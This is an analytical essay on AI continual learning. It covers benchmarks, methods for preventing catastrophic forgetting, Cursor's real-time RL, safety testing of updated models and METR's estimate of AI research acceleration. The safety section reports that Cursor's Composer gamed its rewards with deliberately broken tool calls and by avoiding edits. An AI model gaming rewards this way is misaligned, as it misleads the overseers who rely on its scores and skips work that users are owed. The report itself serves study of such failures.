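The best system gained most in sales forecasting and in mapping radio channels, and hardly anything in poker, disease studies or work on a codebase. Amodei could argue that experience adds little to codebase work because the model can reread the code each time, but the model may also have failed to learn something that a programmer would have. The poker and disease results count against models more clearly, because those tasks have no codebase to reread. In the disease studies, coincidental patterns seem to have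 misled every system.

Two kinds of mistake were common. Some systems focused too much on the latest problem and lost what they had learned before, while others kept relying on an early wrong conclusion despite feedback that their answers were wrong. To tell these apart, Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after a change of conditions, when only old knowledge can help, separately from the gain on the problems that followed. GPT-5.4 with everything in context showed almost no gain on that first problem, so it apparently learned each set of conditions afresh. Sonnet with a notepad retained the most but adapted less well to new information.

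A different problem is that a sequence of tasks may contain nothing worth remembering. To examine this, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks, designed so that part of the solution to an early task is useful in a later one. For example, an agent might reuse evidence it collected for one question to answer another. They compared these with ordinary sequences that did not guarantee this overlap.

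The controlled sequences distinguished good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which barely did so. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. A company can therefore get very different results from the same memory system depending on how repetitive its work is, and a high score on a controlled sequence overstates what memory would add in a job whose tasks have little in common.

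Other tests found similarly mixed results. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gave agents five sequences of 100 tasks each and let them save reusable skills after every task. Agents usually did better working through the tasks in order than doing each one separately, but the benefit varied a lot between models and fields. In *AhaBench* (2026), agents solved mysteries by questioning a partner who knew the answer. Experience with earlier mysteries improved their questions on a new one but did not replace hints.

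### Learning a game in ten attempts

Most of these tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer models have produced different results. Epoch AI's board game test is the best example because older and newer models have taken the same test. It uses Earthborne Rangers, which is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. A model plays ten times and can take notes. Only the last two games count, and the score is the number of objectives completed, up to 21.

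At the launch in July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that models did not improve even over 30 games. The cards a player chooses before the game can roughly double the best possible score, yet the models kept returning to the same few combinations. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's written advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This is much like Patel's example of teaching the saxophone through written instructions, although a later guide with exact steps helped more.

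An outside audit found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI chose not to help the models tidy their notes because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. By October, the notes had improved. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after a ten-game run than after a two-game run, and other leading models completed two or three more. Ou then reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games, and that they improved almost as much as people did.

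The comparison with humans is inexact and based on 13 people. For a model, Epoch AI compares a long run with a separate run of only two games, in which the model must do its best immediately. For a person, it compares the last two games with the first two, which the person knew would not count. This may exaggerate how much people learned, so the models could be even closer to them than the headline result suggests. A high score alone is weaker evidence of learning. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped because it learned to exploit one powerful card, as the best human player also had. Epoch AI has since banned the card.

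Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of abstract games without instructions, rose even faster. When it launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported a score of 99.9%. In one series of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models. For short games with fixed rules, at least, a model can now learn from less experience than a person.

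In the same results, Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. At the same level of effort, it scored 98.6% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning and used OpenAI's own form of compaction. Patel was right to suspect that written summaries lose information, but a model with frozen weights doesn't have to rely on them alone.

Neither test lasts nearly as long as the job Patel has in mind. Ten games of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, about a working week, while a video editor might need six months to learn a host's taste. The games also have fixed rules, whereas an editor has to interpret vague remarks and changes of mind. In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning during 2026, and thought that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Models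 that learn a game in a week's worth of play fit the forecast for 2026. They provide little evidence yet about when models will reach human level, and Patel has since become more optimistic about that.

Which jobs AI has to learn first matters for premise 5. If AI research comes first, a long context and good notes might be enough for much of it, because its code, written records and measurable results make it similar to these tests. An AI that had to take over most jobs directly would need to learn from many more situations where records are poor and feedback is slow, and the case that it could do this without continual learning is still weak.

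## How can a model keep learning without forgetting?

Researchers can now teach a language model a few new things in a row by changing its weights, with little forgetting, but they have shown this only on small models. One person who trains models for a living reports that forgetting returns after hundreds of updates. Promising methods therefore support branch (a) of premise 5, that researchers will solve continual learning soon, but no one has fully demonstrated a solution.

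### One weight, two tasks

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. A simple example has one weight, w, and two tasks. Task A's loss is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and task B's loss is (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. If a model has learned A, training it on B alone moves w from 1 to −1, which lowers B's loss from 4 to 0 but raises A's loss from 0 to 4.

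A developer can add a penalty for moving away from 1. With a penalty of (w − 1)², as strong as B's own loss, training settles at w = 0, with a loss of 1 on each task. With a penalty three times as strong, it settles at w = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (gaining new ones), and no method can avoid it with only one weight.

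A larger network has more room to fit both tasks. Suppose we add a second weight, v, which A ignores, and B's loss is (w + v + 1)². The values w = 1 and v = −2 now fit both tasks perfectly. But ordinary training on B, starting from w = 1 and v = 0, changes both weights equally and stops at w = 0 and v = −1, where A's loss is 1. The network forgets part of A even though it had room for both tasks, because training takes the most direct route to a lower loss on B. Most of the methods below steer training toward a solution that works better for both tasks.

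Researchers first described the forgetting problem in 1989, and it is unclear whether larger models forget less. *Transformer* mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, but *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites several studies in which bigger models with more pre-training forgot less. If those studies are right, scaling will reduce the problem without any new idea, though *RL's Razor* also calls forgetting a persistent obstacle.

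### Old data and extra weights

The oldest remedies keep the network's structure and alter what it trains on or which weights can change. Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, refines the penalty above by estimating how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalising changes to the important ones most. In the example with two weights, A doesn't depend on v, so the penalty applies only to w and training finds the perfect solution. A penalty that treated both weights alike would leave a loss of about 0.44 on each task. Elastic weight consolidation has to store an old value and an importance score for every weight, and in a real network few weights are as clearly unimportant as v.

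Replay mixes old training data with the new. In the example, training on A and B together also finds w = 1 and v = −2. Replay takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. Updating a model the size of Chinchilla on a billion new tokens, mixed with a billion old ones, would take about 8.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/700 of the computation used in its original training. Daily updates would take almost two years to use as much computation as the original run. But the developer has to keep the old data and choose a sample that covers everything the model should remember. A company that adapts someone else's open model usually doesn't have the original data.

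Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones, called an adapter, beside them. For a layer with a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together these contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. One adapter takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video, according to Transformer. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way.

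Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so LoRA never destroys the old abilities. It can still suppress them while the adapter is switched on, and repeated updates to one adapter can overwrite each other. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) lists LoRA among the methods that often lead to catastrophic forgetting when developers apply them repeatedly. A developer could give each task its own adapter, but then something has to choose the right one, and what the model learns in one task doesn't help with the next. According to Transformer, LoRA works for small adjustments but not for large changes in skill.

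### Training on the model's own outputs

Recent research has found that how much a model forgets depends heavily on where its training examples come from. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a model something new, trains it to imitate answers from people or another model, while RL trains it on its own attempts.

To compare RL with supervised fine-tuning, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They tested the language models on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities. RL left the benchmark scores almost unchanged as performance on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks but lowered the benchmark scores a lot, most sharply when the new task was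 mathematics.

Their explanation is that RL changes the model's behaviour less. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One version of it is

KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

where q(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and p(y) is the probability after training. Suppose the original model gives one correct answer 20% of the time, a different correct answer 5% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. RL that rewards any correct answer would ideally end with the first at 80% and the second at 20%, keeping them in proportion. The divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39. A teacher who always writes the second answer would push it to 100%, for a divergence of ln 20, or about 3.00. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved much further from where it began.

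In a small experiment with images of digits and clothes, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. The team also worked out which correct labels would change the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so the advantage comes from staying close to the original model rather than from RL itself. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%, which is a strong relationship, but a company couldn't rely on it alone to certify that an update had done no harm.

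RL needs a reward, which many jobs don't provide. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by having the model teach itself. One copy, the student, is given only a question. The other, the teacher, also has an expert's worked answer in its context window. The student writes an answer, and training shifts its probability for each token towards the teacher's, so in-context learning provides the training signal for the weights.

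The team tested the idea on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. On a set of tool-use problems, the model solved 42% alone and 100% with an expert's answer in context. Seeing a correct answer makes the second score less impressive, but the team read 50 of the model's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid. The teacher also diverged much less from the original model than a model fine-tuned on the same answers did (0.68 compared with 1.26).

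The team then taught one model three skills in sequence: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell as soon as it began learning the next. Self-distillation takes more computation per example because the model must write an answer before learning from it. It also works only if the model can already understand the expert's example.

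Charlie O'Neill of Baseten gave a less encouraging account in September. In 张's transcript of Patel's podcast, he describes adapting a model to a single company or task through many small updates. He says both supervised fine-tuning and distillation on the model's own outputs cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of them. RL preserves general abilities better because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it can add little new knowledge. A model that gives almost no probability to the name of a company's new product will hardly ever generate it, so RL has nothing to reward.

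O'Neill gave no figures, but the account is consistent with the three-skill experiment. If each update destroys 0.1% of the remaining old ability, the model still has 99.7% of it after three updates, a loss no benchmark would detect, but only 74% after 300. An experiment with three skills can show that a method causes much less forgetting than fine-tuning, but not that the forgetting is small enough for daily use.

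Distillation can also restore what a model has forgotten. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, trained an internal company assistant on new knowledge, which weakened the behaviour it had learned in post-training, and then used distillation to recover that behaviour. The developers of DeepSeek V4 and several other recent models use a related method before release, according to Lambert (2026) in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. They train a separate specialist for each field and then distil all the specialists into one model, so later fields can't overwrite earlier ones. This works well for a planned release, but an employee's experience doesn't come sorted into fields with a specialist ready for each.

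### Weights that change at different speeds

The methods described so far could all work with an ordinary transformer. But researchers at Google have tried to build the ability to learn into the network itself, partly by imitating the brain. In people, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly and holds general knowledge.

Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a frozen main model. The memory network updates its weights while the model is in use, whenever the input differs from what it predicted. The main model can't forget because its weights don't change, and the memory doesn't grow with every token as a context window does. But like any fixed-size memory, it eventually loses old details.

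Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this to a range of speeds. Behrouz and colleagues describe the ordinary transformer as a memory with only two speeds. Its record of the context changes with every token, and its weights never change after training. Hope, the model Google built on this idea, adds a chain of blocks that update at speeds between these two. Each block adds up its weight changes over a set number of steps and then applies them together. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, so the faster block can learn something new while the slower one preserves what the model already knew.

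Hope beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but the versions Google tested had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. The roboticist Chris Paxton told the publication Transformer that Hope seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, how far the work went towards continual learning, Behrouz said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

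One weakness is that the blocks still have a fixed amount of room. Passing knowledge to slower blocks postpones forgetting, but every block must update eventually. Google's next step was to add a "sleep" phase, in which the model takes in no new data and works on what it has recently learned. The first half of sleep moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one:

1. The system calculates the next update to the fast block but doesn't apply it yet.
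2. It adds a small set of new weights, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the slower block. It trains only these, until the updated model produces nearly the same outputs as the model did before the update.
3. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, which frees that space for new learning.

Step 2 is another form of self-distillation. The newer version of the model writes the text, and training shifts its probability for each token towards the older version's. The newer version also finishes passages that the older one wrote, and training rewards it for endings similar to the older version's.

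In the second half, which the team calls dreaming, the model writes its own practice material. The system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each promising piece and rewards the model for pieces that improve the copy's performance on the task. It also brings in a randomly chosen part of the network while the model writes, to encourage new combinations of ideas.

The team tested the two halves separately and together. With only the first half, Hope learned new categories of text more accurately on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights than models using elastic weight consolidation, in-context learning or the original Hope design. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had never seen. An ordinary model lost most of its gains when it learned them in sequence through its context window. Hope with three rounds of consolidation did almost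 as well as when it learned each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting of at least one language.

The full method also helped models remember facts. Each model read passages, then answered questions about them without access to the text. SEAL, an earlier method, also has a model write its own training data.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
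|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, and SEAL already had a version of that. Sleep adds two to three percentage points to SEAL's results. Even the best model got more than half the questions wrong after reading 200 passages, so this was still a poor substitute for keeping the text in the context window. In another test, the model solved 80% of abstract puzzles with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but the test used only eight puzzles, and the team had already excluded any that were unsolvable under standard settings.

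Sleep takes a lot of compute because dreaming requires many small fine-tuning runs. It also uses up capacity. The developer can create spare weights in advance and switch them on as needed, but a model that learns for years would eventually run out of them or have to keep growing. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presented the method to a wider audience on 27 October 2026, said sleep would "mitigate" forgetting, which fairly describes the results.

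Sutton is more confident, and on the Sequoia Capital podcast he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, the algorithm that he and Javed want to build on at Oak Lab. Continual backpropagation finds the units that contribute least to a network's output and resets a small fraction of them to new random values while training continues. This mainly addresses a different problem, that a network can become worse at learning anything new after long training. Resetting rarely used units should do little harm to old abilities, but by itself it doesn't stop training from overwriting the units those abilities depend on. Oak Lab is aiming for a trillion-weight system that keeps learning on 20 watts, far beyond anything in the experiments above.

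Millidge thinks that today's models do lose plasticity, and said on Patel's podcast that a company that keeps training the same base model eventually reaches a plateau, which is why companies still start again with new ones. The plateau may be further off than people assumed. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding company Cognition used more RL to raise Kimi K2.7's score on one coding benchmark from 30.1% to 42.3%, even though the model had already been through extensive RL. All three benchmarks in the launch results test coding, so they don't show whether the model became worse at anything else.

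### A model that changes every five hours

The nearest thing to continual learning in a commercial product is Composer, the model inside Cursor's programming tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and converts their behaviour into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep an edit. Using these rewards, Cursor adjusts all of the model's weights, runs tests to catch any serious decline, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

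In live comparisons, this training made users of Composer 1.5 keep the model's edits 2.28% more often and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. It also made the model 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they were measured with real customers rather than on a benchmark. The models are also large. Composer 2.5, a later version, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Training takes a lot of compute for a product of this kind, since Cursor says that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model.

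Composer shows that a company can update a large model several times a day without obviously breaking it, but not that a model can learn one person's job. Every customer gets the same Composer, so it learns what programmers in general like. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is so noisy that training needs large batches. A person who takes in 40,000 tokens a day would need about 68 years to reach a billion. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, but these versions would have far less data to learn from and would face the problem O'Neill describes.

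### What would count as a solution?

张's article gives release speed as one standard for continual learning. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expect the time between model releases to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, at which point continual learning would really be solved. Speed is probably necessary but can't be sufficient, because Cursor already releases versions every five hours and its model still doesn't learn an individual customer's job. Frequent updates also mean that each one can forget much less. A model that updates every hour changes 8,760 times a year, so to keep 95% of an old ability for that year, it could lose no more than about 0.0006% of it in an average update.

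Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect training data from its own experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Current methods still depend on people to prepare neat datasets and plan which parts of the model should change and when. Liu doesn't consider Nested Learning a breakthrough, because the idea already existed and probably only makes the model "forget a little bit less".

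Google's sleep method answers part of this criticism. The model writes its own practice material, and the design fixes in advance which block changes at which step. But people still choose the passages and supply the measure of success used to judge which dreams were useful. Patel's video editor would have to notice for itself that a joke had failed and decide whether the lesson was about jokes in general or only about that guest.

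*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) divides continual learning into five tiers, each of which includes the ones below it. At the first, fixed rules determine what the system learns and when. At the second, the system makes those decisions itself in familiar work, and at the third it can do so in an unfamiliar field. At the fourth it designs its own research, and at the fifth it also chooses its research goals. Current agents are at the first tier and show signs of the second. Patel's editor would need the second or perhaps the third. The top two are really tests of research ability, and an AI could transform much of the economy without reaching them.

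More than 50 professionals wrote the benchmark's 120 tasks. Each task consists of five connected assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, the agent maintains the design of a computer chip. It works out which later bug fixes affect the chip, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers, using what it found earlier at every stage. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

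The shortfall is probably smaller than it looks. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet every one. An agent that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently, would pass 44% of such assignments. If it fails an assignment, all later assignments in the task also count as failures. The score therefore depends on accuracy as well as learning. When agents could see which broad area they had failed in and try once more, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points, which suggests they made limited use of feedback.

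These agents all had frozen weights and learned through notes and saved skills. Asawa and colleagues also tested no methods that update weights, though they hope to add some. The best results on these two benchmarks therefore show how well systems can learn without weight updates. The evidence for weight updates comes mostly from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, which learned two languages, three skills or a few hundred passages. Nobody has yet published a comparison of notes and weight updates in which a leading model learns a job over months. Sholto Douglas's satisfying solution had not appeared in public by early December 2026.

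### Safety tests on a changing model

Even a perfect method of continual learning would create a safety problem, because safety tests apply only to the weights that developers tested. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, said at Davos in January 2026 that machine learning students are taught to treat mixing training with testing as "almost a sin". A model that keeps training after release mixes the two, and its earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

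Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit its training rewards in two ways. Its training originally ignored any attempt in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so on tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to make broken calls to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Without a fix, the number of edits would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues caught both problems and changed the rewards. They argue that such cheating is easier to notice with real users than in a simulation, because users complain when the work isn't done. This helps with bad code, but less with behaviour that users like or can't see. Lambert has warned about behaviour that users like, comparing personalised continual learning to the feedback loops of social media, and would rather companies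 did not offer it to the public under their current incentives.

A developer could repeat the safety tests after every update. Cursor does this with automated coding tests, but people can't carry out a thorough safety review every five hours. If each customer had a separately trained model, there would also be thousands of models to review. Liu adds that when one model contains several learning systems, it is hard to tell which of them caused a mistake.

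Measuring how far a model has moved from the version that passed its tests would help decide when to test again, but it could miss rare dangers. An update that raises the chance of some harmful action from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 to the KL divergence, less than 1% of the distance between the original Qwen model and its self-distillation teacher. So a method that is excellent at preventing forgetting can still let a rare, dangerous behaviour become a thousand times more common.

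LoRA offers some protection, since a developer can remove the adapter and return at once to the model that passed the tests. That limits how long a problem lasts, but only if someone notices it.

The safest choice may be not to update a model's weights after release and to let it learn only through its context and notes. Notes can also change a model's behaviour for the worse, but people can read them, delete them and see when they changed. How much a company would lose by doing this depends on branch (b) of premise 5. If Amodei is right that long contexts are nearly enough, it would lose little. If Patel is right that they aren't, companies that accept the risk of updating weights will have more useful products, and the others will be under pressure to follow.

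## Could AI speed up the research that is still missing?

AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies. The evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to. But so far AI has mostly helped human researchers, and it clearly failed two careful tests of whether it could carry out a new research project by itself. AI may well shorten the wait for a method of continual learning, but it has not yet shown that it can find one alone.

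If AI could speed up the missing research, the dispute about learning on the job would matter much less, because a company would at first need only an AI that is very good at machine-learning research.

### Why AI research might go the way of mathematics

Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. AI's achievements in mathematics were a large part of the reason. Two years earlier he had asked Amodei why language models, which know so much about so many fields, did not make discoveries by connecting ideas across them. They now do this constantly in mathematics.

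Toby Ord points out that there is still very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory mattered more than settling any one conjecture. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and deep learning has made fifteen years of progress without much new theory. Answering thousands of small, well-defined questions would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

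Patel's example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with earlier ones, as a way to train faster and carry information across long texts. An AI system that could work continuously and knew all the related research might have invented the transformer sooner.

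This is plausible, but it relies on hindsight. The example shows that the ingredients were available, but not how many equally promising combinations would have failed. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible combinations and only one works. If each test costs $1,000, trying them all costs $1 million, which any large AI company would pay. But if a method's benefits appear only in a large model and each test costs $1 million, the same search costs $1 billion.

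Continual learning research may be harder to speed up because each candidate method needs a longer test. A company can quickly check whether a change lowers pre-training loss, but a method that prevents forgetting over three updates may fail after hundreds, as O'Neill's experience at Baseten suggests.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about AI's effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no payment.

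The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included models that Anthropic never released, dated by the day most employees got access to them.

| Evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
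| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The results also depend on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR says the lower figure of 1.4x may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

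The unreleased models make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more likely than a single jump. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic could redact anything not already public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial motive, but a company whose research really had sped up would give the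 same reason. The hidden evidence is not decisive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Readers have to take that on trust because Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks, which is the most troublesome of the redactions.

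### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

METR reached its figure partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

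Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. Training compute is only part of what a company uses, because researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

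If AI doubles useful labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applied to METR's 80%, AI labour would account for 44%.

A defender of METR can answer that AI still caused the whole increase, since the company would not have wanted the extra compute without it. That is a fair explanation of the past year, but the need for extra compute matters more for the future, because a company cannot keep doubling its chips whenever its AI improves. With research compute fixed, doubling the labour in this formula speeds up progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times.

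In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have been late to gain from large-scale RL on reasoning. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores also sped up once, by about the same factor, but not until late 2025.

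This fits the timing well, and it would explain why the speed-up looks smaller when METR includes other developers. It is also consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. If the cause was RL arriving late, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at their new speed, but if AI is now doing more of the research with each release, the rise should speed up again. OpenAI's pre-training loss recently fell seven times as fast as before, which is some evidence that RL isn't the only cause, though OpenAI may have achieved this by using more compute.

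### What the companies report

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. It also said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor. By August, according to figures Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as leading.

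OpenAI published a more direct measure on 18 November. Staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46% of them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If each task had an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete five in a row only about 2% of the time. A person who checks each step can still save a lot of time with such an agent, but OpenAI can't yet leave it to do a week-long project unsupervised.

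Spending has also risen quickly. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 of AI a day at the beginning of the summer and more than $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, or at least worth trying when the company pays, but spending doesn't measure how much the research improved.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation be a plausible cause.

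Anthropic's public position changed several times in a few months:

- In August, its public risk report described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.
- In early November, its filing for a stock market listing said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
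- On 10 November, an amended filing said it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, had already concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed it, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not scientifically meaningful when the uncertainty range runs from 1.3 to 3, but it mattered because Anthropic had tied a policy to the threshold.

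### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But even if it were accurate, the company as a whole would not progress 12 times as fast, because AI speeds up only part of the process. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

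1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 2.1x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 2.7x | 6.9x | 20x |

If AI helps with half the work, even infinitely fast AI can only double the total speed, because the other half still takes as long as before. That half might be waiting for a training run or deciding what the results mean. By the same arithmetic, staff could be 12 times as fast at their own tasks while the company is only twice as fast overall, if those tasks used to take up about 55% of the time. Automating the last few per cent of the work adds the most speed. If AI does its share instantly, raising that share from 80% to 95% makes the whole process four times as fast.

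The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that every project needs the same mixture of activities. When code takes less effort to write, researchers can write more of it, for example to run five quick experiments instead of arguing about which one to run. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a more flexible formula, though this is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. Under this formula, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing else.

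Kwa also shows that the growth in code is evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which code is useless without a fixed amount of other work. Under that bottleneck, researchers who spent half their time coding could never use more than twice as much code, but Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much.

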